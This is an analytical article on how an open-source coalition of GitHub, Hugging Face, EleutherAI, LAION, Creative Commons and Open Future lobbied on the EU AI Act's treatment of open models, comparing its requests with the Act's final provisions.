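# The open-source coalition's lobbying on the EU AI Act: what Hugging Face, GitHub and their partners asked for and what the law gave

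## How the draft AI Act came to cover open-source models, and who organised the response

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. On 26 July 2023, while the draft was still under negotiation, six organisations asked for changes to it in a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The six (together, the coalition) were Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future. They were concerned with open-source AI, meaning models, datasets and code that developers put online for anyone to use, study, change and pass on.

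### How an EU law is made, and whom this one binds

The Commission drafts EU legislation. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, then each adopt their own version. Negotiators from all three institutions agree on a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. Every version contains legally binding articles, preceded by recitals, which are numbered paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. Much of the argument over open source was about a recital that conflicted with an article.

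Most duties in the Act fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name. The duties begin when the provider places the system on the market or puts it into service. Placing on the market means first supplying a system in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. Putting into service means supplying it for first use in the EU for its intended purpose. In the final Act, placing on the market is still a trigger, including for models. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that it does not matter where the provider is established.

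A student might upload a model to a public repository for anyone to download free, with no customers and no knowledge of who will use it. It was unclear whether she had placed the model on the market, and whether the company running the repository had become a distributor, the Act's word for anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available. Few people needed an answer in 2021, because the first draft did not cover her model.

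### Three drafts, each wider than the last

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 regulated uses of AI. It banned a few (Title II of the draft), put heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit, and required disclosure (Title IV) for chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes. The proposal did not mention open source, as Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis of Hugging Face noted in *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act* (2023). The rules did not cover a model until someone built it into a regulated system.

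The governments began to change that in May 2022, when France, then chairing the Council, proposed a text on general-purpose systems that included those released as open-source software, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Council's official position, adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022, also covered open-source systems. It defined a "general purpose AI system" as one its provider intends for generally applicable functions such as translation, image recognition or question answering, however the provider supplies it, "including as open source software". Another clause applied the duties even to a pre-trained model that the user would still have to fine-tune (train further for a particular task).

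The Council extended many of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to decide later, in secondary legislation, how they would apply. Creative Commons complained of "a considerable amount of uncertainty for developers" in *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022). Zuzanna Warso, in Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), wrote that neither the Commission nor the Council had treated open-source AI as a category deserving rules of its own. Her criticism is fair, since the Council mentioned open source only to make clear that its rules covered it.

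ChatGPT's release influenced the version that Parliament wrote in the following months. Madiega (2023), in *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act*, describes the joint report that the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees adopted on 11 May 2023. The full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Creative Commons' *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023). The text added a new category, the foundation model, defined as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A new Article 28b set duties for providers of these models, expressly including models under free and open-source licences.

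### An exemption, and the sentence that narrowed it

The same Parliament text included an exemption for open source, which neither earlier draft had, and explained it in three recitals. The exemption covered "AI components", which the drafters did not define but which in practice meant models, datasets and software tools.

Under Recital 12a, the Act should not apply to free and open-source AI components unless a provider places them on the market or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system, a banned system, or one with disclosure duties under Title IV. Under Recital 12b, developing such components collaboratively, or making them available on open repositories, should not count as placing them on the market or putting them into service. Under Recital 12c, developers would have no obligations to a company that later built their component into a product, though lawmakers encouraged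 developers to publish model cards, short documents describing what a model is for and where it fails.

Article 2(5e) made the rule in Recital 12a binding and added that the exemption "shall not apply to foundation models". The exemption therefore still covered the developer of a small code library, but not a volunteer group releasing a language model.

Article 28b may not have applied to open-source developers, since under Recital 12b uploading to a repository still did not count as a market activity. Paul Keller compared the two provisions in Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), on the day of the committee vote, and concluded that an open-source developer could not tell whether Article 28b applied. Because a recital cannot override an article, a cautious lawyer would have advised the developer to assume that it did.

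Keller also doubted whether the exemption covered anything beyond components that do nothing by themselves, since systems that interact with people fall under Title IV. That probably goes too far, because the Title IV limit applies only when a provider supplies the component as part of such a system, and datasets and narrow models kept real protection. The harm to open foundation models was clear, though. In July 2023 the coalition counted several hundred openly available models that already met Parliament's definition of a foundation model.

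### The six organisations and what each had at stake

GitHub runs the largest platform for sharing software code, with 83 million developers in late 2022, more than 22 million of them in Europe. If hosting a model file counted as distributing an AI system, GitHub would have a distributor's duties for millions of repositories it had not written. Microsoft, which has owned GitHub since 2018, was by 2023 also the main investor in OpenAI, a seller of closed models. Microsoft therefore had a financial interest in closed models, and rules that burdened open rivals would not obviously have hurt it. GitHub did not mention its owner in its 2022 position paper or in the joint letter of April 2023. Peter Cihon, senior policy manager, was GitHub's most visible advocate. Thomas Dohmke, the chief executive, and Shelley McKinley, the chief legal officer, made the case to wider audiences.

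Hugging Face, a French and American company whose largest office is in Paris, hosts AI models much as GitHub hosts code. In July 2023 it hosted over 250,000 models and 50,000 datasets. Like GitHub, it feared being classed as a distributor. It was also concerned because it had supported open collaborations such as BigScience, in which more than 1,200 researchers built the language model BLOOM. Hugging Face's *AI Policy @🤗* links the company's growth to its community of developers, so the company had a commercial interest as well as a principled one. Yacine Jernite, who led its work on machine learning and society, spoke for it to the press. Muñoz Ferrandis, who worked on the licensing of open models, wrote about the drafts in detail. GitHub and Hugging Face were still lobbying together in 2026, when they joined Black Forest Labs and Mozilla in a letter, published by GitHub, seeking changes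 to California's AI Transparency Act.

The more basic problem for EleutherAI and LAION was that they were providers. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that began as a volunteer collective and releases language models for other researchers to study. Its Pythia suite consists of 16 models, each saved at 154 checkpoints during training so that researchers can study how abilities develop. If every checkpoint counted as a foundation model, the suite would need 2,464 entries in the EU's database. In its own statement of July 2023, EleutherAI also counted other variants and put the total above 5,000, each needing its own documentation and testing. These figures rest on a pessimistic reading that Parliament's text did not rule out, in which every checkpoint is a separate model and releasing it for research counts as supplying it. EleutherAI promised to comply with whatever law emerged and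 to publish what compliance cost it.

No individual signed that statement. Aviya Skowron is the person most likely to have done EleutherAI's policy work. All Things Open's 2024 conference biography, *Aviya Skowdron* (the title misspells the name), lists Skowron as Head of Policy and mentions work on EU regulation. Skowron and Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, also co-wrote an October 2023 policy post, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, with Lambert, Gyges and colleagues.

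LAION, a non-profit founded in Hamburg, assembles very large public datasets. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on the best known of these, LAION-5B, which consists of image and text pairs. LAION also trains models that link images to language, and these fell within Parliament's definition. Hahn's *Top researchers on the AI Act* reports that LAION's scientific director Jenia Jitsev and co-founder Christoph Schuhmann explained its position to the German technology press.

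The remaining two members neither trained large models nor ran a model repository. Creative Commons, which writes the standard licences that authors use to share their work, was worried about copyright. Parliament wanted providers of generative models to adopt safeguards against unlawful output, and Creative Commons feared that courts or regulators might read this as a duty to install copyright filters. Its chief executive, Catherine Stihler, spoke for the organisation when the trilogues opened, and it announced Brigitte Vézina as a speaker at a Brussels event on generative AI and copyright two weeks later. Open Future, a European think tank on digital commons, had no operations at risk. Keller and Warso supplied much of the coalition's published legal analysis. Warso was more willing than GitHub to regulate models themselves, because she held that foundation models carry risks that nobody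 can fully address at the application level.

### From one company's position paper to a coalition

The open-source response to the AI Act had a precedent in the negotiations over the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive. Lawmakers then wanted platforms to filter what users upload, which made little sense for sites where programmers exchange code. In Tech Brew's *Open-source stakeholders want EU AI Act edit access*, Cihon called the directive a "wake-up call". Many open-source developers got involved, and the final text distinguished platforms hosting copyrighted content from platforms for open-source collaboration. The developers learned that EU lawmakers would write an exception for them if they explained the need early enough.

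GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* says the company had been arguing the developers' case since the Commission published its proposal in 2021. On 20 October 2022, GitHub set out specific demands in a position paper, *EU AI Act* (2022). The paper's central argument was that a model file is one layer of the software in an AI system and does nothing until someone supplies the rest. The other layers are the tools for managing computers, choosing an algorithm and training, along with the programs that run the trained model and the interface through which people use it.

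GitHub therefore asked for a recital stating that code and pre-trained models which cannot produce outputs directly are not AI systems. It argued that a platform hosting such files is therefore not a distributor, and asked for clarity on that too. It wanted the research exemption to protect the sharing of code and models as well as the research itself, and it wanted the Council's clause on pre-trained models deleted. Fifth, GitHub wanted the Act to recognise open source in its own right. It proposed deleting "including as open source software" and leaving open-source systems outside the Act until someone put them into service, or supplied them for payment or as high-risk systems. It based this on wording from Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which had proposed an open-source exception that September.

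This described software accurately but left a gap as policy, because a company building a high-risk product on someone else's model needs information that only the model's developer has. Creative Commons saw the gap and argued in December 2022 that open developers should make information available to downstream users but have no other obligations. Parliament went further and set requirements for the model itself.

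Dohmke argued for exempting developers in a speech in Brussels in February 2023. By 23 March Parliament's negotiators had drafted an exemption, but its last sentence already excluded "fundamental general purpose AI models". In April the six future members of the coalition, including GitHub, objected in a joint letter with Wikimedia and OpenForum Europe, *AI Act open source exemption*, hosted by Open Future. They addressed it to Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who were steering the Act through Parliament, and to Sergey Lagodinsky and Axel Voss, who were negotiating it for the Greens and the centre-right.

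The signatories asked the four members only to strike the one sentence on general-purpose models. They accepted that the Act should cover open-source systems that are deployed commercially or fall into the high-risk, banned or disclosure categories. The letter also reflected the platforms' interest. The signatories wrote that the exemption made clear to users of Hugging Face and GitHub that sharing components openly is not supplying a system.

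Other groups were lobbying at the same time. On 28 April LAION sent its own open letter to about nine members of Parliament, with support from the research network ELLIS and the German AI Association. *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* asked for duties proportional to risk and, where appropriate, exemptions from rules meant for closed models sold as a service. It also asked for public supercomputers, which had little to do with the Act. The Free Software Foundation Europe wanted responsibility to rest with the companies that profit from free software. Its *EU Parliament wants to protect Free Software in AI regulation* (2023) welcomed the committee vote because the text largely exempted non-profits and very small projects.

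The vote was a defeat for the signatories of the April letter, because the committees kept the sentence and only changed its object to "foundation models". Keller's analysis that day already included a fallback, with basic duties for every foundation model, including open ones, and heavier duties for those deployed commercially or at scale. The coalition adopted a version of it in July, and Open Future stressed in its statement on the joint paper (2023) that the six were not seeking a full exemption for open foundation models. In nine months the open-source side had moved from arguing that a model is not an AI system to arguing over which duties model developers should have.

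Cihon told VentureBeat on publication that negotiators had held two trilogues but had not yet reached the provisions in question. Two months later, in a note dated 25 September 2023 (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*), the presidency of the Council of the European Union asked member states whether they would be open to any exemption for open-source AI components, provided that high-risk systems stayed covered.

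## What the July 2023 paper proposed

The coalition wrote its sixteen-page paper for the trilogues and framed its requests as amendments to Parliament's text, the newest and most detailed of the three drafts. Most of the paper describes how people build open models, because the signatories thought lawmakers had only one kind of developer in mind. Cihon told VentureBeat that lawmakers had concentrated on "the API model", in which a company keeps a model on its own servers and customers use it over the internet.

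### The case for open models

The coalition began its argument by distinguishing AI from ordinary software. A programmer who has a program's source code can usually work out why it behaves as it does. A model's behaviour also depends on its training data and training method, which nobody can see by looking at the finished system, so outsiders need access to both to explain a fault.

The paper's main example was Lensa, an app that turns personal photos into glamorised portraits. A journalist reported that it produced sexualised images of women. Lensa ran on Stable Diffusion, whose training set, LAION-5B, was public and searchable, so the journalist could find images in it that encouraged this behaviour. Researchers later used the same data to study how a dataset's size affects such harms. The coalition acknowledged that closed image generators have similar biases, but argued that few people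 outside the companies that make them can trace the cause.

The Lensa case is good evidence for publishing training data but weaker evidence for publishing models. The journalist found the images through the dataset, and she would have had much less to work with if the developer had released the model but kept the data private. The coalition seems to have recognized this, since its idea of meaningful transparency included where training data came from, what it contained and how developers processed it. The scrutiny also came only after people were using the app.

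The paper also argued that open models let small firms compete, because adapting an existing model costs a small fraction of training one from scratch. OpenAI disclosed that training GPT-4 cost 100 million dollars, a figure cited in Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*. Groups can also pool resources. BigScience trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and EleutherAI relied on grants of computing time. Research institutes had released models in Spanish, Basque, French and the Nordic languages, while most commercial developers concentrated on English. By the coalition's count, nine of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub belonged to individuals, nine to academic groups and start-ups, and two to large technology companies. However, popularity on GitHub is a poor guide to who can afford to train a large model,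 and many of those projects may have depended on models from bigger organisations.

Finally, the coalition pointed to two other EU laws then under negotiation. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for digital products, and the revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for defective ones. Both drafts exempted open-source software supplied outside a commercial transaction, whoever had written it, and put the duties on the manufacturer that built it into a product. Cihon wanted the same rule for AI. In an interview, *EU AI Act open source leaders unite to protect open innovation*, he argued that companies seeking a profit should not impose work on the individuals whose components they use.

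This comparison does not fit well with the coalition's own starting point. A manufacturer can read and repair open-source code, but would still depend on a model's developer for information about training. The coalition accepted that developers should document their models, and said that any successful open project needs detailed documentation anyway to attract new contributors.

### The objections to Article 28b

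The coalition called the biggest obstacle the quality management system in Article 28b(2)(f), a set of written procedures for checking that work meets a standard. It argued that setting one up usually requires a final product, which determines the standard, and staff who know both the law and the technology. A volunteer project releasing a research model typically has neither. Muñoz Ferrandis also singled out this duty, saying it could be expensive for laboratories and small firms, but he considered documentation "much needed". The European Parliament had softened the duty by allowing providers "to experiment" in how they met it, but a group with no staff would still have had to create some kind of system.

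The coalition's objection to independent experts is weaker. It feared that regulators might read Article 28b(2)(a) as requiring developers to hire outside auditors, which would be expensive and, for many models, unnecessary. It also argued that anyone can already examine an open model. But Parliament's text required "appropriate methods such as with the involvement of independent experts", so experts were only an example, and a developer could have argued that public scrutiny was an appropriate method too. The real difficulty was that the wording was too vague for a developer without a lawyer to know what would satisfy a regulator. In his May analysis for Open Future, Keller had counted six uses of "appropriate" in the article.

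The energy requirement was a problem for open groups because they rarely own the computers they train on. Article 28b(2)(d) required that models allow their energy and resource use to be measured and logged, and the coalition replied that only the owner of the computing cluster can measure this accurately. EleutherAI went further in its own statement and called compliance impossible, because cloud companies treat some of the information as proprietary. It described a duty to report the data, whereas point (d) mentions only measuring and logging. On either reading, open groups that rent computers depend on the cloud company for the data, and lawmakers could have addressed this by placing a duty on that company.

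Article 28b(3) required providers to keep technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. A loose group of volunteers can easily store the files but may have nobody legally responsible for keeping them. EleutherAI operated for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, and many collaborations never become one.

The coalition used the phrase "full control of the development chain" to describe what Article 28b's duties would together require of a group that rents its computers and has no fixed membership. Tech Brew reported this as a provision of the draft, but the phrase does not appear in Article 28b.

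### Counting Pythia

Article 28b(2)(g) required providers to register each foundation model in an EU database, and EleutherAI's Pythia suite shows how badly that could fit research. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, describe training models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size once on a large collection of English text called the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed, which gives 16 models. For each model they saved one copy before training began, ten during the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000:

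1 + 10 + 143 = 154 checkpoints per model

16 × 154 = 2,464 checkpoints in all

The "nearly 2500 registrations" in the April letter hosted by Open Future come from counting one database entry for each of the 2,464 checkpoints. Only 16 of these are finished models. Another 16 are copies saved before training, which contain random numbers and could not meet a definition that requires training on broad data. A strict count is therefore at most 2,448, and probably lower, since a model a few steps into training has hardly been trained on data "at scale".

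EleutherAI's figure of more than 5,000 includes "variations" of the models as well as checkpoints, but EleutherAI gave no breakdown. Some of the difference may come from an earlier release of the suite, which EleutherAI retrained to correct inconsistent settings, according to its *Pythia 70M*. If the earlier release had as many checkpoints, the two together would have 4,928. Biderman and colleagues also retrained some models on text with altered pronouns to test whether this reduced gender bias, and those would add a few more.

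The coalition described every checkpoint as a separate model. One added sentence in Article 28b could have allowed a single registration and a single set of documents for a whole family of checkpoints. This would have removed most of the problem, but the coalition did not propose it.

### The five recommendations

The coalition first asked for a definition of "AI component", the term Parliament's exemption depended on, but did not supply one. It also wanted negotiators to drop the Council's term "general purpose AI system" and work from an improved definition of a foundation model.

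Its second request was that the final text build on Parliament's recitals, so that jointly developing open components or sharing them on a public repository would not count as supplying them or create duties towards companies further down the supply chain.

In Recommendation III, the coalition supported the AI Office, which Parliament had proposed as a stronger version of the AI Board in the other drafts. It hoped the office and its advisory forum would give open-source developers a place to discuss how the rules applied to them.

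Recommendation IV concerned the exemption for research and development. Parliament's version excluded "testing in real world conditions", and the coalition feared that online demonstrations would count as such testing. Developers often post working demonstrations so that people without programming skills can try a model and find its faults. The coalition preferred the Council's broader exemption, with limited real-world testing allowed. Keller had explained in May that Parliament added the restriction because civil society groups worried that companies would label a pilot project as research and run it on people without the Act's safeguards. The coalition acknowledged the risk of a loophole but did not say what limits would close it. A cap on the number of users, or a ban on using test results in decisions about people, might have answered the critics.

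The fifth and most important recommendation developed the two-tier idea from Keller's May analysis and applied it to each provision of Article 28b. Baseline duties would apply to every foundation model put into service or made available on the market. The remaining duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or passed a threshold set by the AI Office.

| Provision | Duty | Models covered under the coalition's plan |
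|---|---|---|
| 28b(2)(a) | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks; document those that remain | All |
| 28b(2)(b) | Check training data for suitability and bias | All |
| 28b(2)(e) | Write technical documentation and instructions for companies building on the model | All |
| 28b(4) | Disclose AI use, guard against unlawful output and summarise copyrighted training data | All generative models |
| 28b(2)(c) | Achieve appropriate performance, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's lifecycle | Commercial or above the threshold |
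| 28b(2)(d) | Limit energy use and allow for measuring it | Commercial or above the threshold |
| 28b(2)(f) | Set up a quality management system | Commercial or above the threshold |
| 28b(2)(g) | Register the model in the EU database | Commercial or above the threshold |
| 28b(3) | Keep the documentation available for ten years | Commercial or above the threshold |

The July paper asked for less than the April letter, which would have given open models the same protection as other components. The coalition now accepted four of the nine provisions for every foundation model on the market or in service, so Open Future could write that the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption". These four included the safeguards against unlawful output that Creative Commons feared would lead to copyright filters.

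### Problems with the two-tier scheme

The second recommendation made the concession smaller than it looks. The baseline duties would cover models put into service or made available on the market. Under the second recommendation, uploading a component to a public repository would count as neither, and the coalition counted models as components. EleutherAI could then have released Pythia on Hugging Face with no duties under Article 28b. The coalition probably did not intend this, since Keller had written in May that the rules for foundation models should include open ones. But adopting both recommendations as written would have exempted most non-commercial releases.

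The coalition was also inconsistent about Article 28b(2)(a). It objected to the provision's reference to independent experts, but a few pages later it placed the whole provision in the baseline without asking for any change to the wording. A volunteer group would still have faced the uncertainty the coalition had complained about. Deleting the reference to experts, or adding that public scrutiny could serve instead, would have fixed this.

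A more serious problem is that the coalition described the upper tier in two ways. One passage applies the heavier duties to models that are "commercially deployed or reach a particular threshold", and another to models that are on the market or "put into service and exceed a certain threshold". On the natural reading of both, a three-person start-up would face every duty in the table just for selling a small model, which is an odd result for a proposal about proportionality. The second passage could also mean that the threshold applies to commercial models too, in which case the start-up would avoid the heavier duties. Open Future tied those duties to commercial use and mentioned no threshold, but added that they would apply only to deployment "on a commercial scale", which might also spare the start-up.

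A very large model that a non-profit gives away raises the opposite problem. The first wording covers such a model once it passes the threshold. The second covers it only if someone also puts it into service, and Open Future's version does not cover it.

"Commercial" was also a broad term. Law and Krier point out in *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act* (2023) that, under Parliament's Recital 12b, a developer could be acting commercially by charging for technical support or by running a platform that earns money from other services. A company that gave its model away and sold support for it could therefore have been placed in the upper tier.

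The coalition left it to the AI Office to set the threshold and decide whether it should measure computing power, ability or number of users. The office would rely on current research and review the duties periodically. Parliament's negotiators had been no more precise in an April draft, *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), which defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources "above a very high threshold". In August, Muñoz Ferrandis warned against making a model's "power" the main test and asked for more tangible measures, but named none. Leaving the threshold to a regulator makes sense when the technology changes every few months, but it meant that a developer reading the proposal could not tell which tier a large model would fall into.

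### Whether openness makes a model safer

The main objection to open release is that it cannot be undone. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights (the trained parameters) gives up these controls over downloaded copies. LAION acknowledged in its April letter that people with no formal relationship to the developer can modify a released model, and called this intentional.

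Law and Krier, who worked on policy at Google DeepMind, distinguished between letting many people use a model and distributing its weights. They argued that transparency rules can improve accountability but probably cannot stop dangerous models from spreading. Google has a commercial interest in closed models, but their proposal was moderate. They proposed leaving the open models of 2023 unrestricted, having regulators prepare tests for dangerous capabilities, and restricting the release only of future models shown to be more dangerous.

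Jernite answered that openness does not guarantee responsible development, but that responsible governance needs openness. He told VentureBeat that he did not want open developers to be exempt from requirements, but that "requirements should not preclude open development". This is a good reply to anyone who thought the coalition wanted no rules. It does not address the problem of recall, because a developer can document a model thoroughly and still have no way to withdraw it.

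In his interview, Cihon said that bad actors have always used open-source software and the internet, but that people have also used them to build protections, and that lawmakers did not ban email because of spam. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) similarly argues that wider participation brings in more people who can identify and counter threats, as it has in cybersecurity. LAION's second open letter, *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (September 2023), makes the much stronger claim that open-source AI has security "unmatched by closed systems" because people around the world can find and fix its weaknesses. It draws a parallel with the Linux operating system.

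As the Linux comparison suggests, public scrutiny helps with faults that developers and users want to fix, such as the bias in Lensa, but it does much less against deliberate misuse. Linux users install a repair because the flaw threatens them, whereas a person who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install a safer version and can keep the old one. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Cihon's comparison with spam is reasonable for a model that helps people write spam, but not for one that could help them make a biological weapon.

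Law and Krier did not think the models of 2023 had reached that point, though they expected the balance to change within years. For such models, the coalition proposed a threshold that it did not define. Above that threshold, Article 28b(2)(c) would have required developers to design for safety throughout a model's lifecycle. Once the weights are public, part of that lifecycle takes place on other people's computers. This may be the hardest duty for an open developer to meet, but the coalition did not list it among its objections.

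## What the final Act gave the coalition, request by request

Negotiators agreed on the Act on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. In the last weeks of the talks, the main dispute was whether the Act should regulate foundation models at all, and open-source licences were a side issue.

### The trilogue of autumn 2023

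By October the negotiators were moving towards tiered rules, with heavier duties for the most capable models. But in a joint paper in November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, roughly as the Commission's 2021 draft had done.

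Mistral, a Paris start-up that had released its first open-weight model that September, was publicly arguing for much the same thing. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted rules for applications but not for models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to the company and a shareholder. It is unclear how much Mistral influenced the French position, and its lobbying in Paris would not by itself explain why Germany and Italy signed.

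The three governments lost on the main point, because the final text contains two tiers of binding duties. All providers of general-purpose AI models have duties on documentation and copyright. According to *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a guide for Linux Foundation Europe, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Codes of practice have a smaller role in the final text, where providers may rely on one to demonstrate compliance.

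Lawmakers also chose the term "general-purpose AI model", although the coalition had preferred "foundation model". The choice made little difference, since a briefing for members of Parliament treats the two terms as synonyms, according to Osborne.

### The five requests and their outcomes

| What the coalition asked for | What the Act contains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of "AI component" | A description in Recital 103, but no definition in Article 3 | Partly met |
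| Protection for joint development and for sharing on open repositories | Recital 103: sharing on a repository is not in itself monetisation. Article 25(4): relief for suppliers of open components, except general-purpose models | Partly met |
| Parliament's AI Office, open to the open-source community | An AI Office inside the Commission | Met in a different form |
| A research exemption that allows limited real-world testing | Article 2(6) exempts systems and models made solely for research. Article 2(8) leaves real-world testing outside the exclusion for development work | Mostly refused |
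| Tiered duties for foundation models | Two tiers, separated by systemic risk; Article 53(2) lightens the lower tier for open models | Met, and partly exceeded |

The Act's description of AI components settles one argument in the coalition's favour. According to the European Commission's *Recital 103* page, the term covers software and data, "including models and general-purpose AI models". But the description appears only in a recital, and the articles that matter most to open developers treat general-purpose models separately anyway.

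The coalition got less on repositories than the table may suggest. Parliament's Recital 12b would have established that uploading a component is not placing it on the market, whereas Recital 103 establishes only that uploading is not, in itself, monetisation. Monetisation matters because developers who monetise a component should not benefit from the open-source exemptions. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 103* reproduces the list of what counts: charging a price, selling technical support or other related services, including through a software platform, and using personal data for most purposes other than improving security or compatibility. Transactions between microenterprises do not count. A company that gives its model away and sells support for it can therefore lose the exemptions, much as Law and Krier had warned about Parliament's draft.

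A student who uploads a model for anyone to download free has not monetised it, but she may still have placed it on the market, depending on whether she acted in the course of a commercial activity. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that lawmakers drafted the Act without accounting for researchers who publish on GitHub and Hugging Face alongside their papers, and proposes amendments to give them more certainty.

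The platforms did better. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI system available on the EU market. Unlike the definition of a provider, this one does not mention models, so hosting a model file should not make GitHub or Hugging Face a distributor. Hosting a complete working system still might, and Hugging Face hosts tens of thousands of demonstrations with the software to run them.

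The AI Office has the name the coalition wanted, but Article 3(47) makes it a function of the Commission rather than the strengthened AI Board that Parliament had planned. Every reference to the office in the Act means the Commission. Open-source developers have still had some access to it through the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models.

### Research and public demonstrations

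Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. This follows the Council's draft, which the coalition had praised. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, a limit the coalition wanted to soften but lawmakers kept.

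The coalition had feared this would stop developers from posting demonstrations online. That now looks less likely, because Article 3(57) defines real-world testing narrowly, as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose in order to gather data and verify that it conforms with the Act. Putting a research model online so that people can look for its faults does not fit this definition well. The developer of a chatbot demonstration may still have to tell users they are talking to a machine, which is a small burden.

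Article 2(6) exempts only AI developed for the "sole" purpose of scientific research and development, which limits its value to open science. EleutherAI made Pythia for research, but anyone may build a product on it, and the coalition presented such reuse as a benefit of open release. A developer who advertises a model for both research and products will find it harder to rely on the exemption.

### The four open-source provisions

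Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems or as systems that fall under Article 5 (banned practices) or Article 50 (disclosure and labelling duties). Parliament's version had exempted "components", but negotiators changed this to complete systems during the trilogue.

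Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption for systems "surprisingly limited", and Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, also finds the Act's open-source exemptions very narrow. Osborne goes further, arguing that the Act imposes no obligations on systems outside the three excepted groups, such as spam filters, so their developers gain nothing from an exemption. This is nearly right. Article 4 requires providers of AI systems in general to support their staff's understanding of AI, and Article 2(12) lifts that duty, though few open-source developers will notice the difference.

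Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies parts for it must sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The duty does not apply to suppliers who offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, "other than general-purpose AI models". The exemption therefore covers people who publish open code libraries or datasets but not developers of open language models.

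Article 53(2) lifts two of the four basic duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out all four:

- (a) keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, for the AI Office and national authorities to request;
- (b) give information to companies that want to build the model into their systems;
- (c) have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
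- (d) publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

An open model is exempt from (a) and (b) if its licence allows access, use, modification and distribution, and its developer publishes the parameters, including the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use. Models with systemic risk are not exempt.

Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU to deal with the authorities before they place a general-purpose model on the market. Article 54(6) exempts providers of open models, again unless the model has systemic risk. This may be the most useful of the four provisions for an American non-profit such as EleutherAI, which would otherwise have to find a European organisation willing to take on the role.

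Articles 25(4) and 53(2) are hard to reconcile. Suppose a bank builds a credit-scoring system, which is high-risk, on an open language model. Article 53(2) exempts the model's developer from preparing any information for the bank, but Article 25(4) requires the two to have a written agreement about the information the bank needs. The developer may not know that the bank has downloaded the model. A licence with thorough documentation attached might count as an agreement, but Article 25(4) is unclear on this.

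### What open developers still owe, and what they no longer owe

The copyright policy and the training summary apply to every general-purpose model, open or closed. The policy must respect "reservations of rights", the notices with which copyright holders can refuse data mining of their work. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page gives the lawmakers' reason, which is that releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

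The coalition had made much the same point about training data in its own paper, so it could hardly object. The reason doesn't fit LAION and EleutherAI well, because they publish their datasets, yet they still have to produce a summary and a policy for any model that the Act covers.

These duties are broader than the ones the coalition had accepted. Parliament's draft required a summary only of copyrighted training data, and only from providers of generative models. The final Act requires a summary of all training content for every kind of general-purpose model. But Article 53 omits the draft's duty to prevent unlawful output, which had worried Creative Commons.

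In other respects the Act is more lenient than the July 2023 paper. The coalition had accepted that all foundation models on the market should have a risk assessment, checks of training data for suitability and bias, and technical documentation. Lawmakers dropped the first two for all general-purpose models without systemic risk, open or closed, and Article 53(2) waives the documentation for the open ones. The requirement for a quality management system, which the coalition had called the biggest obstacle, does not apply to models. Developers also do not have to enter each model in a database, so EleutherAI did not need to make 2,464 registrations for Pythia.

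The documentation waiver is the hardest of these to defend. A developer can meet its conditions by publishing the weights, a description of the architecture and instructions for use, without disclosing how it tested the model or what faults it found. A company building on that model may then know less about its limits than a customer of a closed model, whose provider has to explain them. Anyone can test open weights themselves, which partly makes up for the missing information. But the coalition had said that successful open projects need detailed documentation anyway. If that is right, the waiver mainly helps developers who document poorly.

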